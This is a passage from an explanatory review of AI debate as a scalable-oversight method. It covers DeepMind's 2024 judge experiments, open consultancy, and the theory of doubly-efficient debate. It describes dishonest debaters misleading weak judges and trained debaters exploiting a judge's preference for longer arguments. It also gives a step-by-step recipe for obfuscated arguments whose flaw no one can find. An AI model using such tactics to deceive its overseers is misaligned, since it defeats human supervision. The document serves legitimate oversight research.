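Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, chose the wrong answer, to find out why debates fail. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, which consists of logic puzzles, and twelve from TruthfulQA, so none involved a hidden text.

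In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge decided wrongly because of its own reasoning error. In the other, the honest debater had argued badly. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. Debater and judge were both Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the same model could spot an error while debating and still miss it while judging. This fits the researchers' suspicion that judges give too little weight to the debaters' arguments.

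The failures on TruthfulQA were more varied:

- In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer.
- In two, the honest debater had made obvious mistakes.
- In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.
- One was a logical error by the judge.
- One was impossible to decide without outside information.

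The six ambiguous cases are partly a fault of the test, because a judge who accepts an unusual but defensible reading hasn't exactly been fooled. But ambiguity would still be a problem with a better test, because many of the questions on which people would want an AI's honest opinion are loosely worded, and a debater who can choose the interpretation can easily defend a bad answer.

Weak play by the honest debater explains only three of the 24 failures. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, by contrast, the honest debater had often left out important evidence, which led to the wrong verdict because the judges could not see the story. In the DeepMind transcripts, the judge had the evidence it needed but usually judged it poorly.

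The sample is small, though, and covers only two of the five closed tasks. It includes only failures by a judge as capable as the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges whose results matter most for weak supervision, may have failed for other reasons.

### How DeepMind read the result

Kenton and colleagues described their findings as weakly promising for debate, and said the main challenge for future work was to show an improvement over a judge who answers alone. They suggested that the unaided judge may have been unusually hard to beat because developers train language models largely to answer questions directly, and choose between training methods using tests made up of direct questions. Judging a debate is a much less familiar task, so on this view some training in it could close the gap. They did not test the idea, although Radhakrishnan's earlier success in training a judge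 on a hidden-text task gives it some support.

They also noted that no people took part and none of the models was close to superhuman, so the study can't show whether a person could follow a superhuman debater's argument. They added that all the debaters had been through training that rewards honesty, which may have handicapped whichever one had to lie.

Later in 2024, Shah and colleagues summarized the result more bluntly. They wrote that when no information was hidden from them, weak judges with access to debates did not outperform weak judges without them, and they did not mention the exception of GPT-3.5. They thought this was because the models were not very good at judging the debaters' arguments, which were themselves quite good.

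The 24 transcripts offer limited support for that diagnosis. If the AI judges represent the weak supervisors of the future, their poor judgement counts against debate, because debate is supposed to work for such judges. If they are a bad imitation of human judges, people might do better, as they did in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text study. The DeepMind team took the second view and set out to train its judge models to be better proxies for human judges. It planned to train the debaters after that and check whether the gaps had closed.

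## Did judges catch the stronger model's mistakes, and did better debaters help?

In the main comparisons of the 2024 study, the researchers told each model which answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. In training, a model would instead defend the answer it prefers, which is usually right if the model is strong. The danger is that when the model is wrong but argues well, the judge may believe it and reward the mistake. Kenton and colleagues therefore also measured how well judges did when the stronger model defended its preferred answer.

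### Letting the model choose its side

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) introduced the idea of letting a consultant choose its own answer. The model picks an answer and writes a justification. A less capable judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the model's reward. Roger points out that this is close to how developers already train models on human feedback.

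He was thinking of models that might be trying to subvert their overseers. Letting such a model choose its side can be less risky than it sounds, because its reward depends only on convincing the judge. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, a model that maximises its reward has to argue for the correct answer, whatever its other goals are.

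Roger thinks open consultancy could even beat debate. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge is so erratic that the verdict on any one debate is nearly random. If the model can't predict the judge's errors, it still does best by picking the side that wins more often on average, which is the true one. Roger would therefore take the trained model's choice, not the judge's verdict, as the final answer. He put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the models.

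A commenter on the post doubted that truth has any such advantage when the judge hears only one side. The commenter could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge would have to choose between them. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very smart AIs, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but he was unsure when and on which tasks this would start to matter.

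### How DeepMind built the open versions

Kenton and colleagues reused the arguments they had already generated. Each question had a consultancy for the right answer, a consultancy for the wrong one, and a debate. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, giving it the document on the hidden-text tasks, and kept only the consultancy that defended its answer. In the debates, they called the debater defending that answer the protagonist and its opponent the antagonist.

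Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer to 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with pictures. A judge who always agreed with it would get the same scores.

Relabelling the debaters can't change a judge's overall accuracy in debate, because the transcripts and verdicts stay the same. It only lets the researchers look separately at the questions the protagonist got right and wrong. The effect on consultancy is much larger, because the filter removes most of the runs in which the consultant defended a false answer. The "open" consultant also never chose a side during the conversation. It was instructed to win with an assigned answer that happened to be its own. The experiment can therefore show how judges respond to a model that defends its own answer, but not which side a model would pick after learning what the judge prefers.

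Roger noticed that, in the first version of the results, weak judges in open consultancy scored lower than they would have by simply trusting the consultant. The DeepMind team checked their code and found that the filter had mistakenly used the weak judge's answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant had chosen. Fixing this raised the weak judges' accuracy to roughly that of Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly.

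### When the stronger model was wrong

In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges equally whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy gives a different ranking. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did better with open consultancy than with open debate. The strongest judge did about equally well with both on the closed tasks and the picture task, but the weaker judges did better with consultancy on the closed tasks.

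An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right, as it would on the closed tasks, and the judge behaves as follows:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts (of 84) | 82 | 70 |
| Mistakes the judge catches (of 16) | 1 | 9 |
| Judge's accuracy | 83% | 79% |

Consultancy is more accurate even though the judge misses 15 of the 16 mistakes. A judge who accepted everything would be 84% accurate, which is better than either method.

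A judge beats blind trust in the model only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. When the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who wrongly rejects a tenth of the right answers must catch more than half of the mistakes to break even. When the model is right 88% of the time, the same judge must catch almost three-quarters of them. So as models improve, deferring to them becomes harder to beat on overall accuracy, even if the few remaining mistakes are the ones people most need to find.

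The two columns also imply very different training incentives. In consultancy, the judge approves right answers 98% of the time and wrong answers 94% of the time, so the model gains almost nothing by being right. In debate, the judge approves right answers 83% of the time and wrong answers 44% of the time. The debate judge is less accurate overall but gives the model a much stronger incentive to correct itself.

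Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same objection to judge accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are truthful enough for OpenTrust to beat any protocol that relies on a weak judge, although it involves no oversight at all. They propose measuring the agent score difference instead,

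log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability it gives to the false answer after the model argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes both completely.

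Something close to OpenTrust has happened in practice. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 judge answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to logic puzzles. In consultancy the judge agreed with the consultant every time, so it was right exactly as often as the consultant, 60.8% of the time. On their preferred measure, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, this judge scored 0.378 out of 1 because it never identified a wrong answer.

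When a consultant defended a wrong answer, DeepMind's judges were less accurate if the consultant had chosen the answer itself than if the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong model's own mistakes fall on harder than average questions, whereas assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers a second possible explanation, that models argue better for what they believe. Both explanations could be true, and DeepMind's data can't separate them. Either way, a test that assigns wrong answers at random makes judges look better at catching mistakes than they would be in training.

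The contrast between debate and consultancy has also held up on other kinds of questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judge claims about Covid and climate change. Both judges became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct verdict and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less in debate, especially for the smaller model.

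The rules of open-role debate may partly explain why judges rejected some right answers. The antagonist has to oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist is right, so the judge always hears a strong model arguing for a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one, as in the 2018 proposal. They think this might improve accuracy, but they did not test it.

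### Measuring how persuasive a debater is

Debate training rewards debaters for winning, so it matters whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues had found that judges become more accurate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis on a wider range of tasks with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that submitted the best of four drafts.

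These debaters met each other in 512 debates, split equally among the tasks. Each debate consisted only of two opening statements, judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues had, but on a scale where a lead of 500 points, not 400, means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. They then used a computer search to find the five ratings that made the actual results most likely.

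They then repeated the calculation, treating each debater as two players, one when it defended the correct answer and one when it defended the incorrect answer, which gives ten ratings. The gap between a model's two ratings measures how much easier it is for that model to win when it defends the correct answer.

All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer than for an incorrect one, and winning with the truth was easiest on the closed tasks. More capable models generally had higher ratings, but GPT-3.5's rating was lower than its abilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the Gemini judges preferred arguments from their own model family, in which case the ratings partly reflect that preference.

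### Better debaters, slightly better verdicts

On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and defending the truth gave a slightly larger advantage. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judges' accuracy varied little between debaters, and the advantage of defending the truth showed no clear trend. Results were similar with a weaker judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, although Gemma 7B's rating was higher. Kenton and colleagues conclude that stronger debaters had a relatively small effect on accuracy, and that Khan and colleagues' finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

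The Elo formula shows why the trend in the gap matters. Suppose two copies of the same model debate, one defending the truth, and the gap between the model's two ratings is D. The truthful copy wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/500)),

which is also the judge's accuracy. The model's overall rating doesn't appear in the formula. With a gap of 150 points the judge is right about two-thirds of the time, however skilled the model is, and with a gap of 300 points about 80% of the time. Better debaters can improve the verdicts only if they widen the gap, which means that their skill has to help them more when they are right than when they are wrong.

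A positive gap can appear even when the arguments don't help. If a judge ignores the debate and relies on what it already knows, and is usually right, debaters with the true answer will usually win, so every debater will have a positive gap. Such a judge would also rate good and bad debaters similarly. Both patterns appeared on the closed tasks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged more accurately without a debate than with one. Kenton and colleagues give a related explanation for the difference between the two kinds of task, which is that judges depend more on the debaters on the hidden-text tasks because they can't get the information anywhere else.

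### What the ratings imply about training

These results somewhat ease the worry that rewarding persuasion will produce better liars. More persuasive debaters did not make judges less accurate overall, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants did.

However, the comparison is little help in judging the effect of training a given model to persuade, because Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ in knowledge and reasoning as well as persuasiveness. A more capable model can make a better case for the truth because it understands the question better. Comparing the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro is a better test, since they differed only in that one chose its most persuasive draft. Choosing among drafts did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, yet it seems to have raised the model's rating. This is weak evidence because the selection was mild, but it suggests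 that at least some of what makes an argument more persuasive has nothing to do with whether it is true.

A small experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, using 100 primary-school arithmetic problems, is more encouraging. They gave the debaters a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not have. The debaters that were better at persuading the judge also had a larger advantage when they argued for the truth, even though there was no text hidden from the judge. DeepMind found no clear trend on this kind of task. But the five debaters here were also different models or had different tools, so the same doubt applies. The judge may also have lacked only reliable arithmetic, which a debater can supply much as it would supply a quotation.

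None of these debaters could learn from a judge's verdicts. Drafting four arguments and keeping the best one finds a weakness in the judge only if one of the model's ordinary drafts happens to exploit it. Over many rounds of training, a model can discover a weakness and then exploit it every time. When Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained debaters, the critic's attacks grew much longer in early runs and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

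## Can an honest debater win without working much harder than a liar?

Whether training teaches debaters to tell the truth depends partly on how much harder it is to argue honestly than to lie. If a lie is easy to tell and hard to refute, a model trained on wins and losses will learn to lie.

The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count for each half of the range, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of up to n bits. For 1,000-bit numbers that is about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could carry out. Alice can invent a false total immediately, but a Bob with limited computing power would have to guess which half was wrong. An honest Alice couldn't work out the true total either.

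In the published version of their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that debate rules may work in theory, where debaters have unlimited computation, but let an honest model win only by searching through every possible solution. They proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem directly, and the judge needs very little.

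### What the definition requires

The term "doubly efficient" comes from research on delegating calculations, in which a weak computer checks the work of a powerful but untrusted one in far less time than the calculation took. The methods are doubly efficient because both checking the result and proving it correct take a manageable amount of computation.

Those methods work only for calculations with an exact definition, such as running a given program. The best known of them rewrite the program as equations and test the equations at random points. A person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair has no formula to rewrite. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore represent human judgement by an oracle, a black box that takes a short question and returns yes or no. Complexity theorists already knew that the main theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail once a calculation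 can consult an oracle. Having two debaters compete makes it possible to check such calculations again.

A real person answers when the judge consults the oracle, but when a debater consults it, the model predicts what a person would say. The debaters may lie about their predictions. Only the judge's questions take human time, so the theorems count only those.

The task itself is a set of instructions, M, that takes T steps to carry out. Each step is either a small calculation or a question to the oracle. Alice claims that the outcome is yes, and Bob claims that it is no. The quality of a protocol depends on two probabilities:

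- Completeness, c: if the true outcome is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness, s: if the true outcome is no, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does, as long as Bob is honest.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. "Whatever Bob does" includes using unlimited computing power, while the honest debater must finish in polynomial time. Any protocol that meets the definition therefore makes it easier to tell the truth than to lie, at least on the problems it covers.

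This is also the argument for training models through debate. Under such a protocol, the debater with the true answer always has a strategy that it has enough compute to carry out and that wins more than half the time, though training may fail to find it.

### Alice writes everything down and Bob points to one line

The simplest protocol assumes that all human judges would give the same answer to the same small question. Suppose a charity has 5,000 expense claims and wants to know whether it spent more than £100,000 on travel. Someone has to judge whether each claim counts as travel and, if it does, add the amount to a running total.

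1. Alice, who says that the charity did spend more than £100,000, writes out all 5,000 lines, each with her judgement and the new running total.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, for example line 3,127.
3. The judge looks at claim 3,127 and at the running totals on lines 3,126 and 3,127. A person says whether the claim counts as travel, and the judge checks the addition. If the line is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

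If Alice's final total is false, at least one line must be wrong, because if every line followed correctly from the one before, the total would be correct. Bob finds a bad line by doing the audit once himself, predicting what people would say. If Alice's list is correct, every line Bob could name will pass. The honest debater always wins, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

In general, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T. The factor T comes from carrying out the instructions once, and the log T from keeping track of the place. The judge asks a person at most one question, however long the task is. A lying Alice saves little by being lazy, since she still has to write out T lines, and Bob works harder than she does by a factor of at most about log T. Extra computing power doesn't help her, because any false list contains a bad line.

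Alice has to write the whole list before Bob replies. Otherwise, if the judge asked her for the total on line 3,126 after Bob had challenged line 3,127, she could invent a total that made line 3,127 correct. Another way to prevent this is to put the question to a separate copy of Alice that doesn't know which line is in dispute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced this method, called cross-examination, to debate in 2020. It is easy to do with language models because the experimenter can ask the same model again with the earlier messages removed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include both methods in their definition, which lets the debaters and the judge question copies that can't communicate and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript.

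They also have a protocol that needs no cross-examination. It halves the dispute in each round, as the prime-counting game does, until one of the 5,000 claims is left after 13 rounds. This is practical because the honest debaters can carry out the whole audit, whereas they couldn't count all 1,000-bit primes. However, the judge has to read the complete state of the calculation in every round. In the audit that is only the running total, but in a calculation with a large working memory it could be enormous.

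In the debates described so far, everyone knows the instructions in advance. In a version for open-ended tasks, Alice first proposes a solution, such as a contract or a research plan, together with a justification. The debaters then argue about whether careful checking would approve it, and the work required is much the same. However, the theorem assumes the honest debater already has the solution and counts only the work of defending it. It does not show that an honest model can find a good solution with as little work as a dishonest model needs to find a bad one that looks good.

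### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, and this breaks the simple protocol. Suppose 10% of people would count a certain kind of taxi receipt as travel, and the charity has 1,000 of these receipts. If Alice writes "travel" beside every one, Bob can't prove any single line false, because some people would agree with it. Yet a fair sample of opinion would almost never produce her list. A dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes herself, so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues noticed this weakness in 2018 and left it as an open problem.

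Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having Alice state probabilities and taking the choice of outcome away from her. Each of the T steps works like this:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. For a question about a taxi receipt, this is the share of people who would say yes.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.81 make 0.43.
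3. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the answer for this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. If Bob thinks that Alice has misstated the probability, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts this one question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. If the two differ by more than a set margin, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict. The two random numbers work as a joint coin flip. Their sum is random if either debater picks its number at random, and neither debater can choose a number to cancel out the other's, because each number comes from a separate copy. An honest Bob stops the debate when Alice's figure is clearly wrong. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by stopping it when her figure is right, because the sample will probably agree with her.

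Irving's short post about the work, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), reduces the protocol to a few lines of code. Alice gives a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program flips a coin with that probability and moves on, and if he rejects it, the program calls the judge and ends.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Under the researcher's plan, the model searches for studies and discards any with clear methodological flaws. It keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, then combines their results statistically and looks for reasons why they differ. The plan corresponds to M, and the oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw.

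Alice carries out the plan and quotes the relevant text from each study. Suppose she leaves one study out and says that three-quarters of people would agree it has a clear flaw. Bob thinks she is wrong and stops the debate. Only the question about that study goes to human raters. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, Alice wins.

The raters decide only whether Alice predicted their opinion correctly, not whether the study is actually flawed. Likewise, every verdict under these protocols can at best match the answer that the instructions would give if people answered all the small questions. If most people misjudge some kind of study, an honest debater will accurately predict that mistaken judgment and win. The researchers leave open whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. In their slides for the 2024 conference presentation, they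 list the danger that debaters will exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

### The price of noise

Alice's probabilities can't be perfect, and small errors may add up over thousands of steps. The theorem for noisy judgement therefore needs a condition on the task, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call K-Lipschitz. Let O be the real pattern of human answers and O′ any other pattern. The condition is

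|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

K measures how much the final result changes when the answers to the small questions shift. If the result depends on a single judgement, changing the probability of that judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the result by one point, so K is about 1. If a contract passes only when all of its 100 clauses are acceptable, and practically everyone accepts each clause, then lowering the acceptance of every clause by a hundredth of a point lowers the contract's chance of passing by about one point, so K is about 100.

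For any task that meets the condition, their main theorem promises a protocol with these costs, up to constant factors:

| Protocol | Work for the honest debater | Human judgements per debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | Unlimited | May grow with the length of the task |
| 2023, exact judgement | T log T | At most one |
| 2023, noisy judgement | K² T log T | K² |

With noisy judgement, completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5. The instructions are now random, and the theorem assumes that they give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. The protocol loses part of that margin. Errors in the stated probabilities can shift the result by up to 1/150, and unlucky samples account for the rest of the loss. The chance that a false claim wins is therefore at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5. An honest debater is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, but repeating the debate and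 taking the majority verdict can raise this as close to 100% as desired. Reaching 99% takes about 130 debates.

The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, which is why the paper calls it constant. It is still enormous. The published protocol sets a precision d = 150K, rounded up, and when Bob stops the debate the judge collects

r = 192 d² ln 100

answers to the disputed question. With K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. In the caffeine example, nearly 20 million people would have to say whether one study has a clear flaw. For the contract with K = 100, the figure is about 200 billion.

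The sample is so large because the judge has to measure opinion very precisely. With K = 1, Alice's figure can differ from the sample's by at most 1/600. If she says 75%, she loses if the raters come out below about 74.8% or above about 75.2%. The proof also uses a loose statistical bound. A tighter textbook one (Hoeffding's inequality) would reduce the sample to about 3.3 million, which is still far more opinions than anyone could collect on one step of one debate.

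The honest debaters have a similar burden. In the proof, each estimates every probability by simulating human answers, which takes about 60 million simulations per step for a task of 10,000 steps. A model that could state its probabilities directly would not need the simulations, but it would have to predict the share of people who say yes to within a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming such accurate predictions may credit the debaters with too much power.

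A language model judge that answers yes or no assigns a probability to each answer, so reading that probability once could replace millions of samples. But the model's probabilities would have to match those of the people it stands in for, and the theorem doesn't cover how closely they do.

Better instructions can also reduce K. In the contract example, the instructions could ask several people about each clause and follow the majority, so that one stray answer no longer makes the whole contract fail. The debaters would simulate the extra answers, and the judge would still settle only one dispute. This helps when most people agree, but when opinion is evenly split, taking a majority makes the result more sensitive to small shifts. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the theorem no longer guarantees that debate reduces the judge's work.

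The proof itself is not in doubt, because Google DeepMind also wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and said the exercise was useful mainly for learning the language. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, explains that the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness and measures running time only by counting questions to the oracle. The Lean version also uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem a little stronger. Its constants differ from the published ones, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean version where in doubt. The 20 million figure therefore applies to the published protocol and is not a minimum for every protocol of this kind.

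### Would one debater be enough?

All of these guarantees need an honest opponent who looks for errors and reports them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that these assumptions may not hold. The 2023 theorems don't require equal ability, since the honest debater beats a liar with unlimited computing power, but they do require a truthful debater. If Bob doesn't try to expose Alice, or misses the bad line, the judge will accept a false result.

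Chen and colleagues replace the opponent with spot checks. A single model commits to all of its answers, and the judge checks a random selection with the help of cryptographic tests. This works when the outcome is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. If 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the outcome, the judge needs on the order of 100 human judgements. They think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much.

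Random checks fail when a single error matters. If one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is unacceptable, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 99% of the time, whereas an honest Bob can go straight to it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, for much the same reason, no single-prover method can work for every calculation that consults an oracle. Their least demanding protocol for robust tasks protects only against cheaters with limited computing power. Their oracle gives exact answers, so their totals leave out the extra work needed to handle noise, which makes the 2023 figure so large.

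A second debater therefore helps most on tasks where every part has to be right. When judgements are noisy, these tasks also tend to have a high K, so the 2023 protocol takes the most work on the tasks where it most improves on spot checks, unless majority votes can lower K.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2023 theorems count human judgements, while *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. Its measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count.

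The researchers describe a problem as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob either names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points out that the output Alice has written is actually 1. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and then three more bits, the value of that gate and of its two inputs. The total is

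log₂(number of gates) + 3.

This is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 33 bits for one with a billion, because doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit.

The same trick can reduce the judge's work. Suppose the judge in a debate reads everything and reaches a verdict by some fixed procedure. Alice can write out the steps of that procedure, and Bob can point to an error in them. The judge then checks only the step Bob points to instead of carrying out the whole procedure. If the procedure needs a circuit of m gates, the judge reads only log₂(m) + 3 bits.

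Combined with the 2018 theorem, this leads to the main result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2026. The problems that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by letting the algorithm use a fixed note of polynomial length for each question length. Roughly, any problem that a debate can settle with an efficient judge, it can also settle with a judge who reads very few bits.

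According to the paper, a question of a million bits would take only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the minimum when every bit matters, because the verdict of a judge who reads 20 bits can depend on only about a million positions. The theorem allows the actual number to be a multiple of this, but if the judge's procedure needed n³ gates, the bound would still be only 63 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most a few bits.

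It may be a long time before anyone can prove which practical problems require the judge to read more than the minimum number of bits. The researchers show that if some efficiently solvable problem required at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best comparable lower bound they cite is about 5n, so proving that the judge must read even slightly more would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

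The theorem about PSPACE/poly assumes all-powerful debaters, as in 2018, and the researchers list the case of limited debaters as an open problem. An honest debater might therefore again have to do a calculation that no real model could finish. The 23-bit result avoids this problem because both debaters only need to evaluate a million gates. But it has no oracle and no noise, and the judge checks a rule of logic that is either satisfied or not. The 23 bits and the 20 million opinions are compatible because the bits are needed to find the disputed step, and the opinions are needed to settle it when people disagree.

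### Arguments that no one can write out

The most important limit of doubly-efficient debate is that the full argument has to exist in a form people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their theorems for calculations that a patient person could verify by reading every step. Debate saves almost all of that reading, but it does not let people verify anything they couldn't have verified slowly. This suits an audit, a contract or a review of published studies. The judge in these theorems is short of time, but it has access to everything and can settle any small step. The judges in DeepMind's 2024 experiments, by contrast, read whole debates and often misjudged them.

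A very capable model may reach some correct answers by a kind of trained intuition, without being able to list steps that a person would accept one by one. It might recognise a promising drug molecule or a strong move in Go this way. In his 2023 post, Irving described the paper as "just a baby step" and expected later work to use several oracles, some representing machine heuristics that people don't have.

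In the 2018 theory, Alice and Bob could explore an exponentially long argument, which no one could write out, by following a single path through it. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, accept that the 2023 protocols lost this ability and cover a more limited class of problems. The 2023 paper raises the question of whether an intermediate theory could keep the honest debater's work manageable without requiring a complete written argument. The main obstacle is that when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponentially long to find.

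## What happens when no one can find the flaw in a false argument?

This problem arises in recursive debate, which works like the prime-counting game. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, Bob disputes one, Alice breaks that one down, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen explains the appeal of recursive debate. A capable model may solve a problem in steps that it can check easily and people can't. Suppose the solution takes 1,000 steps, and each would need another 1,000 to spell out for a person. The full explanation would be a million steps long. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob names one, and she spells out only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. Each further level adds 1,000 steps to the debate and makes the full argument 1,000 times longer. The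 saving depends on Bob naming a step that is wrong.

### Debates about physics between people

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that an honest debater often can't find the flaw in a false argument. They ran debates between people on physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They hid no text from the judges, who knew less physics than the debaters. To qualify, a judge had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

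Barnes and Christiano changed the rules over many debates to block the tricks they saw. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, so the new format made both sides state precise claims and then dispute one of them. Some debaters chose ambiguous words and settled the meaning later, so Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination against them. Since nobody can copy a person, they proposed that a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement should answer for the debater.

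One strategy survived all of this. A dishonest debater could build an argument that contained a fatal error somewhere, in such a way that neither side could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and they give a recipe for making one:

1. Start with the false answer.
2. Pick a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would help to support the answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true.
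3. Assert the sub-claim, and assert that it implies the answer.

At least one of the two assertions must be false, but nobody in the debate knows which, because nobody knows whether the sub-claim is true. The debater then splits each assertion in two in the same way. In a version that Barnes and Christiano wrote in formal logic, exactly one assertion is false at every stage. After ten stages there are 1,024 assertions, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

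Bob can honestly say only that each piece is probably fine and that the whole argument is certainly wrong, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is true. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which any piece they check will almost certainly be correct. The honest arguments were also long. Two that Barnes and Christiano had only partly written out already had more than 20 pieces each. In such arguments, the two sides might disagree only about whether a final piece is 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point, and few people can judge physics that reliably.

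As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They studied only a small set of questions, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their explanation is plausible, though. Experts are often confident because they have solved many similar problems, and an obfuscated argument can use sub-claims that this experience doesn't help them judge. A reader suggested that Bob could argue that the whole approach looks suspicious. The reply was that his reason may be only a feeling, from doing a lot of physics, that this way of setting up the problem makes things messy, and he can't easily justify that to someone who hasn't done the physics.

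### A number that both sides know is not prime

Factoring illustrates the problem. Suppose Alice claims that 9,047 is prime, although it is 83 × 109. A number is prime if no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it, and the square root of 9,047 is about 95. Alice makes ten sub-claims: no number from 2 to 10 divides 9,047, no number from 11 to 20 does, and so on up to 91 to 100. Only the one about 81 to 90 is false, and Bob can find the 83 with a pocket calculator.

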